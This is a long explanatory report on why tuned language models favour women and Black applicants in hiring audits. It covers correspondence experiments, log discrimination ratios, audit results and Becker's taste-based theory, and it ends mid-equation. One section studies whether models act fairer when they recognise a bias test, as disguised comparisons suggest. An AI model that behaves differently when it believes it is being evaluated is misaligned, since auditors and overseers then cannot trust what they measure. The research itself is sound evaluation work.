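# Why tuned language models favour some demographic groups: taste, statistical inference and overcorrection

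## How demographic tilts are measured and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Companies have begun using these models to judge people, especially job applicants, and researchers have begun testing their judgments. In a common test, a model assesses applicants who have the same qualifications but differ in sex, race or disability. Many current models tend to favour women over men and Black candidates over White ones, and some rate disabled candidates lower.

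A *demographic tilt* is a difference in how a model treats people who differ only in a stated or signalled group membership. The term is neutral about the cause. Under the *equal-treatment standard*, group membership should not change a decision between otherwise identical people, so a tilt in either direction is a fault. The cause still matters, because a tilt that rests on a false belief about applicants probably needs a different remedy from one that developers introduced by accident.

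### From text prediction to a tuned model

In the first stage of training, developers feed a very large body of text to a network of adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and have it assign a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a *base model*, which is trained to continue documents, so if it is given two résumés and asked to choose between them, it may write a third résumé instead. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, left one small base model out of their tests because it needed too many retries to give a valid answer.

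A model can pick up habits even at this stage. Patterns in how people write about names and jobs, or about disabled colleagues, help predict the next word, so training tends to preserve them. The training text also includes diversity statements, court rulings and a long academic literature on discrimination, so nobody can tell in advance which way a base model will lean.

*Post-training* covers everything that developers do to the model afterwards, and produces a *tuned model*, the kind that the public normally uses. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns by predicting text, but the text now consists of requests paired with answers to imitate. For Olmo 3, a model family with fully open training data, Wang and colleagues counted 2,152,112 such examples. Of these, 110,295 belong to a safety portion, which draws on collections of harmful requests, jailbreak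 attempts and refusals. Such training can change hiring decisions even if none of the examples concerns hiring. A model that has learned to object to slurs, or to speak up for groups that have suffered discrimination, might behave similarly when it assesses résumés.

*Preference tuning* usually follows. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, a person or an AI judge marks the better one, and training makes answers like it more probable. In a common version, developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judge's verdict as a score, then use reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by that score) to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The model can pick up a habit from the judges at this stage. They might prefer answers that favour an under-represented candidate, or mark down every answer that looks prejudiced against women but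 accept equivalent answers about men. Either pattern could change the model's behaviour without anyone writing a rule about hiring.

Researchers compare a base model with the tuned model that developers made from it, a *matched pair of models*, to separate the effects of text prediction from those of post-training. Wang and colleagues studied ten such pairs and found much larger tilts in the tuned models. This method isolates the effect of post-training as a whole, but it cannot separate the effect of supervised examples from that of preference tuning, because both have usually happened by the time anyone tests the tuned model.

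### The correspondence experiment

The tests come from labour economics. Survey data seldom settle whether employers discriminate, because the employer sees the whole application and the researcher sees only part of it. Two workers who look alike in the data may have looked different to the person hiring. Some researchers sent trained actors to interviews instead, but no two actors are alike in every respect, and actors who know the purpose of a study may behave in ways that produce the expected result. In a *correspondence experiment*, the researcher sends out applications instead of actors and counts the replies. The applications are identical except for a signal of group membership, or the signal is assigned to them at random.

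In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés between July 2001 and May 2002. Most advertisements received a pair of stronger résumés and a pair of weaker ones. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, nothing else about the résumés can explain the gap.

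An extra year of work experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 percentage points, so a White name had about the same effect as eight more years of experience. Such a figure is a *trade-off rate*, which expresses a demographic effect in units of a qualification. Better credentials did not close the gap, since a stronger résumé raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

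Two decades later Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran the experiment on a far larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies, with up to 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county. Within 30 days employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Men and women fared equally well on average, because some companies favoured men, others favoured women, and the two cancelled out. In a test of language models, the average tilt across many models or occupations could likewise be zero even if individual models or occupations had large tilts in opposite directions.

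### Identity cues and the form of the question

An *identity cue* is anything that shows the reader of an application which group the applicant belongs to. Names are the traditional cue, but they are imperfect. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They had to discard some, including Maurice and Jerome, because many people do not think of them as Black names even though they are statistically distinctive. Some employers may not notice the name at all. A name may also suggest social class, but the evidence on this is fairly reassuring, since Kline and colleagues could not detect any difference in contact rates between first names of the same race and sex.

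Other characteristics need other cues. Kline and colleagues used dates of birth for age, high-school clubs for sexual orientation and pronouns for gender identity. Dialect and hobbies can also serve as cues. First names don't signal disability, so the applicant has to disclose it. In the language-model experiment by Wang and colleagues, a block of text near the top of each résumé states the candidate's gender, race and disability status. An explicit label removes any doubt about whether the reader picked up the cue, but it is less realistic, since few real résumés state the applicant's race. A model might well respond differently to a label than to a name, which is a reason to check before pooling results from the two.

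Researchers also vary the form of the question. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, stayed close to the original design. They showed a model one profile at a time, with the name as the only cue to race, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a telephone screening, so both members of a pair could pass, or neither. Wang and colleagues showed the model two résumés side by side and asked it to answer "1" or "2", so one candidate always lost. Because this forced choice introduces a *position effect*, a tendency to favour a candidate because of its place in the prompt, they shuffled the order and included position in their calculations.

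### The log discrimination ratio

Percentage points are a poor common unit for comparing such experiments, because similar gaps in points can hide very different proportional gaps. The racial gap was 3.2 points in the 2004 study and 2.1 points in the 2022 study. But employers in the earlier study called back very few people of any race, so White names received 50% more callbacks in that study and only 9% more in the later one.

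Economists who pool many experiments therefore work with ratios. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, define the *discrimination ratio* as

discrimination ratio = (positive replies ÷ applications, minority group) ÷ (positive replies ÷ applications, comparison group)

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and 0.75 means that the minority group received 25% fewer positive replies. For Bertrand and Mullainathan's data the ratio is 6.45 ÷ 9.65, or about 0.67. Half as many replies (0.5) and twice as many (2) are effects of the same size in opposite directions, but they lie at different distances from 1. The natural logarithms of these ratios, −0.69 and +0.69, are equally far from 0. This logarithm is called the *log discrimination ratio*. Zero means equal treatment, a positive value means an advantage for the group, and a negative value means a penalty.

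To turn a log ratio back into a percentage, raise *e* (about 2.718) to that power and subtract 1. Wang and colleagues report +0.119 for women across their tuned models. By hand:

e^0.119 ≈ 1 + 0.119 + 0.119²/2 + 0.119³/6 ≈ 1 + 0.1190 + 0.0071 + 0.0003 ≈ 1.126

The models selected women about 13% more often than otherwise identical men. The logarithm is close to the percentage difference when it is close to zero, but less so further from zero, where −0.53 means 41% fewer rather than 53%.

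The figure of 0.119 is a regression coefficient, because the two candidates in each pair also differed in their qualifications. The equation has the form

ln(probability of choosing *i* ÷ probability of choosing *j*) = β × (difference in group) + δ × (differences in qualifications) + λ × (difference in position)

with a separate β for gender, race and disability. Each β is the log ratio that remains once qualifications and position are equal. The same equation yields trade-off rates. A year of education had a coefficient of 0.122, so being a woman counted for about as much as one more year of education.

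The phrase "13% more often" can mislead. In a forced choice between two otherwise identical candidates, odds of 1.126 to 1 mean that the woman wins about 53 times in 100 and the man 47. Human employers don't have to choose exactly one candidate, and in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for any of the study's applicants. A log ratio from paired choices and one from callbacks have the same scale and zero point, and their signs are comparable, but comparisons of their sizes are less reliable.

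### How human employers compare

The usual human yardstick is the meta-analysis by Lippens and colleagues, which brought together 306 correspondence experiments from 169 articles, with more than 900,000 applications in all. Wang and colleagues take their benchmarks from its journal version of 2023:

| Comparison | Discrimination ratio (95% interval) | Log ratio | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
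| Women and men | 1.04 (1.01–1.07) | +0.04 | 4% more for women |
| Black and White applicants | 0.68 (0.64–0.73) | −0.38 | 32% fewer for Black applicants |
| Disabled and non-disabled applicants | 0.59 (0.53–0.66) | −0.53 | 41% fewer for disabled applicants |

The small advantage for women is the least certain of these numbers. In the 2021 working paper, it appeared only after outliers were removed or the estimate was corrected for small studies, and Lippens and colleagues suspected that experiments from 2002 to 2010 accounted for it. The direction of the two penalties is much more certain than their size. Nearly two thirds of the pooled experiments took place in Europe, and American studies often find smaller gaps. The contact rates in the experiment by Kline and colleagues give a log ratio of only −0.09 for race. For disability, Wang and colleagues cite an American experiment in which applicants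 who disclosed a disability received 26% fewer expressions of interest, a log ratio of −0.30. *Disability discrimination in hiring* (Schwitter and Chatzitheochari, 2025) reviewed 69 experiments and also found significant callback gaps that varied in size.

*Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logged ratio to 2,928 effects from hiring and rental housing. It estimates that racial and ethnic discrimination is about 15% stronger in hiring than in rental housing.

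### The candidate explanations

All these numbers measure how groups are treated, but not the motive. Kline and colleagues set out to measure unequal treatment "however motivated", and Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that existing economic models explained their full set of findings poorly. IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* ranks disabled people as the group that faces the most discrimination, but calls the extent of productivity's role uncertain.

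There are four candidate explanations for the tilts of tuned language models. *Taste-based discrimination* would mean that a model treats a group differently because of a preference about the group itself, regardless of how productive it predicts the members will be. *Statistical discrimination* would mean that it uses group membership to infer qualities that the application does not show, which is *inaccurate* statistical discrimination if its beliefs about the group are false. *Overcorrection* would mean that post-training meant to remove a bias has produced a bias in the opposite direction. The tilt may also be something that theories of human discrimination do not describe, such as a learned response to the wording of a demographic label that involves neither a preference nor a belief.

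## What audits of language models find, and how firm the pattern is

Since 2024 several research teams have run correspondence experiments on tuned language models. Most report that the models slightly favour women. The results for race vary more, and one of the largest audits found no preference for any group that passed its main statistical test.

### Women usually have the advantage

Gao and colleagues based their yes-or-no test on 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. They wrote four sets of matched applicants for each advertisement, which gave 48,048 pairs of men and women per model. Ten of the twelve models released in 2024 or later answered "yes" to women more often than to men, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no detectable gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 points.

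Tests with real applications show a similar pattern. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, used applications for teaching jobs that they had obtained from a Texas school district through a public records request. Their working paper, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, describes how they changed names, titles and pronouns to make eight versions of each of 801 applicants' files, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial groups. Eight models then read the résumé and interview transcript and rated the candidate from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men. In repeat tests, GPT-3.5 still rated women higher when the team reworded the prompts, left out the transcripts, added a reminder of federal anti-discrimination guidance, or replaced the district with a mostly White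 one in West Virginia.

Small differences in scores can matter at a cut-off. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, each combining a name with randomly drawn education, experience and skills. Women scored 0.45 points higher than comparable men. If an employer took everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% of the pool, White women would pass 1.4 percentage points more often than White men, and Black women 1.7 points more often. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), the team's own summary of its later work, reports an advantage for women in four other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

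These audits signalled sex mainly through names, but the prompts in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) stated it directly, describing, for instance, a young Black woman with a degree. Eighteen models scored 32 such profiles ten times each for a bank loan, a job as an operations manager and a rented flat. On a scale of 0 to 100, women scored 0.53 points higher than men for the loan, 0.37 for the job and 0.72 for the flat. In each setting, at least 16 of the 18 models favoured women, although the difference was statistically significant for no more than ten of them.

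The tilt is clearer when models must choose between two people. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) gave 20 models pairs of documents, one about a man and one about a woman, and repeated each choice with the sexes swapped. In twelve scenarios where being chosen is a benefit, such as a promotion or a mortgage, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. The log ratio, ln(56.4 ÷ 43.6), is about 0.26, roughly twice the figure Wang and colleagues found for hiring. The woman's share fell to 54.1% when Rozado deleted the line stating the candidate's gender and left only the names to indicate it.

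Rozado also tested twelve scenarios where it is bad to be chosen, such as a layoff, an eviction or a deportation. The models chose men 51.3% of the time, so the advantage women had in competitions for a benefit almost disappeared when the models decided who should suffer a loss.

The pattern has exceptions that depend on the job. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese hiring, describes an experiment by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill. ChatGPT reproduced that gendered framing when it evaluated candidates. However, An and colleagues found the advantage for women both in jobs with many female workers and in jobs with few.

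### Race depends more on the audit

The same audits disagree more about Black applicants:

| Audit | Cue to race | Question | Black applicants compared with White ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 13 models from 2024 on | Name | Yes or no, one applicant at a time | 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points more "yes" answers in nine models, no detectable gap in four |
| Gaebler and colleagues, 8 models | Mainly name | Rating from 1 to 5 | Moderately higher in most models |
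| An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Name | Score from 0 to 100 | Men 0.30 points lower, women 0.16 points higher |
| Chupilkin, 18 models | Explicit label | Score from 0 to 100 | 0.94 points higher for credit, 1.14 for hiring, 1.62 for housing |
| Rozado, 20 models | Label and name, then name only | Choice between two | Extremely small advantage over White candidates, none with names only |

Of the nine gaps that Gao and colleagues found, the two in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. None of the thirteen models significantly favoured White names.

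Most pairs of applicants get the same answer, and the gap comes only from the pairs that don't. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so its gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has the largest gap in favour of Black names, at 3.01 points. Even this model gave both applicants the same answer in 85% of pairs. In the other 3,643 pairs, the gap implies that it accepted only the Black applicant about 2,180 times and only the White applicant about 1,460 times.

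The result for Black men is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. In An and colleagues' data, Black candidates scored only 0.07 points below White candidates on average, but that average combines a penalty for Black men with an advantage for Black women. With a cut-off at 80, Black men would pass 1.4 percentage points less often than White men. According to VoxDev, most of the five models in the later study, which included models from 2024, penalised Black men. Gao and colleagues report the racial gap for both sexes together, so their headline figures could also combine different effects for men and women.

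With Chupilkin's labels, all 18 models leaned towards Black applicants for the job and the flat, and 14 did for the loan. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the exceptions on the loan. A university degree added 2.13 points to the job score, and being Black added about half as much. For the flat, being Black added more than a degree did, because a degree counted for less there. These comparisons probably make the effect sound more important than it is. All the job applicants met every essential requirement, their average score was 94.7, and one score in seven was a perfect 100, so a one-point difference would change few real decisions.

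Language models can show larger demographic gaps when prompts are more realistic or decisions more selective. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that leading models treated the groups almost equally when given simple prompts with an instruction against bias. Gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared when the prompts included details that a real employer might add, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Where there was a gap, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men in every model and scenario. Racial gaps also appeared when the only cue was membership of the alumni network of a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly White one such as Georgetown. Selectivity plausibly matters because a stricter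 standard puts more applicants near the borderline, where a slight preference can change the decision. An audit with a bare prompt and well-qualified applicants may therefore miss preferences that would appear in use.

### Only one model carries the "before"

Gao and colleagues report that GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White people and men, while later models favour Black people and women or show no preference. They tested many later models, from eight developers, but only one early model, and other audits of GPT-3.5 gave conflicting results. In the teaching applications, it rated women and racial minorities higher, by about as much as the average model in that study. In the scores collected by An and colleagues, it favoured women and penalised Black men.

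*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two further résumé audits, both of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found no such bias but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. Because the two audits disagree so much about one model, they cannot show how models in general behaved in 2023.

Some other early evidence does suggest a preference for White men. The University of Washington (2024) reported that three embedding models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time when ranking more than 550 real résumés, and never favoured a Black man's name over a White man's. Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar the texts are. They are a poor baseline for tuned models that answer questions, because they are a different kind of system.

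Newer models show no steady trend either. Within OpenAI's family, GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black names by 0.61 points and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed no gap. The Claude models moved the other way, as Claude 3 Haiku (2024) had no detectable racial gap and its successor, Claude Haiku 4.5, favoured Black names by 0.70 points. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) concluded that recent models had largely lost their explicit gender and racial biases but kept biases about educational background. However, Chupilkin's experiment, which includes models from 2026, found both demographic tilts again when the prompt named the groups.

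### A large audit with almost no tilt

The form of the question may explain this disagreement. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 invented appeals for money, modelled on real crowdfunding campaigns, with names signalling race and sex. When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants received 0.09 points more than White ones, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored higher than White ones. When the same models ranked several appeals side by side, Black claimants had no advantage and Asian claimants came 0.067 of a place behind White ones, so the format changed which groups the models appeared to favour.

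*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether this happens in decisions that the law regulates. The researchers took twelve applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage, put 40 names on them, and sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications with ties allowed.

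The main analysis had 36 planned comparisons. For each combination of three domains and three question formats, it compared women with men and each of three racial groups with White applicants. Even if no model favoured any group, about two of the 36 tests would look significant at the 5% level by chance. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore applied a standard correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. None of the comparisons was significant after the correction, and the reversal that Lukk had found did not appear.

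The strongest sign of a preference in hiring was that Black applicants were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. This is equivalent to one extra point for about one application in 21. Four of the five models rated Black applicants higher. The difference was not significant after the correction, though it would have been without it. It is in the same direction as Lukk's result and about half the size. In the yes-or-no decisions, the racial gap was 0.2 percentage points in the other direction and indistinguishable from zero.

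A null result can mean that there is no effect, or that the study was too imprecise to find one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this with *planted controls*, inserting disparities of known size into the triage rankings and running the usual analysis on them. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but with intervals that included zero. The method would have detected a moderate disparity in those rankings, but it could easily have missed one as small as those in dispute.

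They also used an *equivalence test*, which asks whether the data can rule out an effect of a given size. The researcher chooses a margin in advance. If the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that margin on both sides of zero, any real effect is probably smaller than the margin. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's results, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 of a place for rankings. For the hiring ratings, the estimate was 0.047 and its standard error 0.023, so the far end of the interval is

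0.047 + 1.645 × 0.023 ≈ 0.085

where 1.645 is the multiplier for a 90% interval. This is just inside 0.090. For hiring rankings the first 150 sets of applications gave a bound of 0.174, far too wide to settle anything. They added 600 more sets and brought the bound down to 0.052, inside the margin. They had decided on this extension after seeing the first result, and report it separately for that reason. The rankings for lending and triage remained too imprecise to exclude a penalty of the size that Lukk found.

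The hiring tests rule out a racial tilt as large as Lukk's, but not one half that size. They also covered narrow conditions, with names as the only cue, minimal prompts, and only twelve applications per domain. A name can change a yes-or-no answer only if the application is close to the model's borderline, and twelve applications may include few such cases. Gao and colleagues had many more chances to find them, because they tested thousands of combinations of job and applicant. That may be why they found a gap of 1.04 points in Qwen3.5-397B, one of the five models that Vohra and Ravikiran also tested.

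The format of a question can also change the size of a measured preference without reversing it. Rozado notes an earlier study in which models preferred women when choosing between two résumés but came closer to parity when rating each résumé singly. A faint preference would produce this pattern. Rounding to a whole number often hides it, since two nearly equal applicants both get a 4, but a forced choice must favour one of them. Rozado's 56.4% and the rating advantage of 0.047 points are therefore closer than they look.

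### Ties and recognisable tests

A model that notices it is being tested for bias may behave better than it would in use. Lukk's experiment seemed to show this. When the models divided $10,000 between appeals that were identical except for the names, the typical model split the money equally every time. Lukk then disguised the comparison by giving each claimant a different story, and balanced the stories across groups over many prompts. Equal splits fell to 2% of the racial comparisons, and the average gap rose from $36 to $121 between racial groups and from $25 to $102 between men and women.

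The models may be suppressing a preference because the test is obvious, but Lukk acknowledges that equal division is also the sensible answer when two appeals are the same. Vohra and Ravikiran added a control that partly separates these explanations. They showed models four copies of one application that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied all of these copies, as they did when only a name suggesting race differed. Ties therefore aren't evidence of special caution about race. Nor are they evidence of equal treatment in harder cases, because identical applications give the model no reason to prefer anyone.

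Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models what they thought each request was for. Given a list of possible purposes, the models called every undisguised racial comparison a test of fairness or bias. They said the same of 70% of the disguised comparisons and 74% of placebo comparisons that contained no racial contrast. The 70% figure therefore doesn't show that the disguise failed, because the list itself had prompted the answer. When the models had to describe the purpose in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias for 89% of the undisguised comparisons, 2% of the disguised ones and none of the single applications.

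This is reassuring for audits that show one application at a time with only a name to signal the applicant's group, as Gao and colleagues did. It is less reassuring for side-by-side comparisons of identical candidates. Prompts that state an applicant's race may also look like tests, but Vohra and Ravikiran did not try any such prompts.

A model can also answer neutrally while assigning biased probabilities to the other possible answers. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, audited twelve models that can choose from a fixed list of answers. Most of these models attach a probability to each option. On questions about people where the text gave too little information to answer, one commercial model chose "unknown" 99.5% of the time, but the small probabilities it assigned to the other answers still leaned towards stereotypes.

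### The order of the candidates

The position effect is often as large as the demographic one. In Rozado's favourable scenarios, the models chose the first candidate 57.2% of the time, slightly more often than they chose the woman. In the rankings by Vohra and Ravikiran, the effect of being listed first was 0.094 standard deviations, and the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference between those two figures is uncertain, so they show only that the effects are of comparable size.

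The direction of position bias varies. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, asked four models to compare pairs of résumés, edited so that one was clearly better qualified. All four picked the stronger résumé much more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that reversing the order of two options changed between 0% and 72.6% of answers, depending on the model.

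Balancing the order of candidates stops either group from gaining from position on average, but a strong position effect can still hide a demographic tilt. In *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation*, three models had to assign either a male or a female nurse to a patient. For technical tasks, the models gave both nurses the same score and then always chose Candidate A. The man was Candidate A in half the trials, so men got exactly 50% of the assignments. That figure doesn't show how the models would treat men and women if order did not decide the choice. For intimate care, where the scores differed by sex, men got 25%.

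In real use, applicants might not be listed in random order. If an employer's software lists them alphabetically, a model that tends to choose applicants near the top of the list would favour any group whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet, even if race and sex had no effect on its choices.

### Which tilts are firm

It is fairly well established that models released since 2024 tend to favour women. The advantage does not depend on a particular cue or on forced choices, and it appears in models from most developers. Some models do not show it, such as GPT-5.4-mini in the test by Gao and colleagues, and its size depends heavily on what the model is asked. An employer who used a model to make yes-or-no decisions might see a gap of a percentage point or two, while one who used it to choose between close finalists might see it pick women 54 to 56 times in 100.

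The advantage for Black applicants is firm only when the prompt states their race. When only names signal race, the advantage ranges from zero to about three percentage points, depending on the model. The upper end of that range is somewhat larger than the 2.1-point gap in favour of White names that Kline and colleagues measured among large American employers, but most models are well below it. It is unclear whether Black men share the advantage, because the audit that reported on them separately found a penalty. None of these audits varied disability, and the main evidence on it comes from the 29-model experiment by Wang and colleagues.

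Individual names can also affect scores. Roy and colleagues put Indian surnames on their résumés, some associated with historically disadvantaged castes and tribes and some not, and found no significant difference in scores between the two groups. But GPT-OSS-120B gave one version of a résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Other pairs of names produced large differences in the opposite direction. A model can therefore violate the equal-treatment standard in individual cases without favouring any group overall.

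## Taste-based discrimination: a preference about the group itself

The idea of taste-based discrimination goes back to the economist Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). In Becker's account, an employer dislikes hiring from some group and will give up money to avoid it, even if the employer knows that the group's members are good workers.

### A price on group membership

Let *q* be the output that an employer expects from an applicant, in dollars a year, and let *d* be the extra cost that the employer attaches to hiring from the applicant's group. The employer acts as if the applicant were worth

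value = q − d

and hires whoever has the highest value. For applicants outside the group, d is zero. (Becker expressed d as a share of the wage, but a fixed sum keeps the arithmetic short.)

Suppose that Ana belongs to the group, Ben doesn't, and both would earn the same wage. The employer expects $52,000 of output from Ana and $50,000 from Ben, but subtracts d, here $3,000, from Ana's figure. That leaves her at $49,000, so Ben gets the job and the firm loses $2,000 a year. Ana would have to produce more than $53,000 to be hired.

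A negative d represents favouritism. If d is −$3,000 and Ana's expected output is only $48,000, the firm values her at $51,000 and hires her over Ben. It again loses $2,000. *Profit vs morality* (Bunel and Tovar, 2019) follows other economists in separating favouritism towards one group from hostility towards another. We can't distinguish the two from a choice between a man and a woman, because the choice depends only on the difference between their values of d.

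Becker's d is closely related to the trade-off rate. If choices follow the rule above with some randomness, the odds take the form

ln(probability of choosing *i* ÷ probability of choosing *j*) = k × (difference in q) − k × d × (difference in group)

where k is the strength of the effect of expected output on the choice. Dividing the coefficient for the group by the coefficient for a qualification removes k and leaves −d, in units of that qualification. For women, Wang, Shen and Thaler's coefficients give a d of about −0.98 years of education. But the same coefficients could come from models that "expected" women to be better workers. The regression includes only the qualifications on the résumé, so any such belief would be absorbed into the coefficient for gender. A trade-off rate therefore measures the size of a taste only if something else has already shown that the tilt is a taste.

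### What the theory predicts

New information about an applicant changes q but not d. If a test revealed exactly what Ana and Ben would produce, an employer with a taste for discrimination would still treat them differently, but one who had only been using her group to guess Ana's output would have no reason to.

The theory also predicts that the employer loses output, though often not much. Suppose the true difference between two applicants is equally likely to fall anywhere between −$15,000 and +$15,000. A d of $3,000 changes the decision only when the group's member is better by less than $3,000, which happens in 10% of pairs. The average loss in those pairs is $1,500, or $150 per hire over all pairs. Because the employer holds the group to a higher standard, members of the group should also perform better once hired. The outcome test is based on this prediction.

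Taste-based discrimination should weaken or disappear as it becomes more expensive, and Bunel and Tovar describe two experiments on people in which it did. Using about 16,000 advertisements for used cars in Israel, Zussman found that sellers replied less often to buyers with Arab names, but the gap vanished when the Arab buyer offered 7.5% more. Tyran and Hedegaard had Danish students choose between a more productive partner from another ethnic group and a less productive one from their own. Although it cost them money, 38% discriminated, and a 10% rise in the cost reduced discrimination by about 9%. These amounts measure the strength of a bias but do not always identify its cause, because a seller who merely thought Arab buyers were less reliable might also accept a higher offer as compensation.

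Employers can also discriminate to satisfy other people's tastes. If a restaurant's customers dislike being served by members of some group, hiring from that group lowers revenue, so the customers' taste reduces q itself. An unprejudiced owner who cares only about profit will then discriminate. Becker expected competition to drive out employers who pay for their own tastes, but catering to customers' tastes is profitable, so competition does not discourage it. Customers' preferences do not excuse discrimination under American law. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *The customer isn’t always right* (2021) reports a $60,000 settlement by a furniture retailer that allegedly told a transgender applicant they would not mix well with customers.

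### What would count as a taste in a model

Becker's theory describes choices and makes no claim about feelings, so it can apply to a language model even though the model owns no firm and loses nothing when it picks the weaker candidate. The theory does require the choices to have a certain structure, and the audits give only partial evidence that the models' choices have it.

A model with a taste for a group should favour that group even when the question changes. The advantage for women is largely consistent across cues and question formats, while the advantage for Black applicants is less so. But a general taste for women should also make a model less likely to choose them when being chosen is bad, and Rozado's results fit this poorly. Women's advantage there was a log ratio of 0.26 for benefits but only 0.05 for harms. A single value of d can produce both figures only if qualifications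 or chance matter far more for harms.

The trade-off rate should be consistent too. If being a woman is worth one year of education, and a year of education is worth two years of experience, then being a woman should be worth two years of experience. The usual regression cannot test this, because it gives each attribute a single coefficient and so forces the rates to agree. A test would compare the rate among weak and strong candidates, or across similar jobs. In Chupilkin's experiment, being Black was worth more university degrees for a flat than for a job. This rules out a single trade-off rate for all settings, but it doesn't rule out the theory, since people may also mind a group more in one setting than in another.

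Finally, if the tilt is a taste, it should persist even when it means choosing a weaker candidate. Many audits compare identical applicants, so they can't distinguish a taste from a habit of breaking ties in favour of women, which would vanish as soon as one candidate was clearly better. Wang, Shen and Thaler found the tilt among candidates whose qualifications differed, so it is probably more than a tie-breaker. A stricter test would give the model each candidate's measured output, instruct it to maximise output, and see whether it still chose a less productive woman. None of the hiring audits described so far did this.

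A tilt that passed every test might still not amount to liking one group more than another. In *Discrimination Preferences*, Gagnon and Nosenzo (2026) study people's moral preferences about discrimination, which can include a commitment to equality between protected groups. A model would have a negative d whether it favoured Black applicants as redress for past discrimination or for no reason at all.

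A language model's preferences can be measurable but easy to change. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money in simple games. Most models preferred equal splits, and their estimated aversion to inequality was stronger than that of people in similar experiments. But their choices shifted when the researchers hid the social context or used control vectors, which are learned adjustments to a model's internal activity. A taste for a demographic group could likewise appear under one prompt and disappear under another.

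### The constant gaps in *JobFair*

In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to separate tastes from inferences. They took 300 real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, removed names and other signs of gender, and made three versions of each. One had the line "Gender: Female", one had "Gender: Male", and one had neither. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, scored every version from 0 to 10. The researchers then ranked the three versions of each résumé by score, giving tied versions the average of their ranks. The female version ranked above the male one on average for all ten models, and the gap was significant in at least one industry for seven of them.

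To find the cause, the researchers cut the résumés to about 10%, 40% and 60% of their content and fitted the equation

rank gap = α + β × log(number of words)

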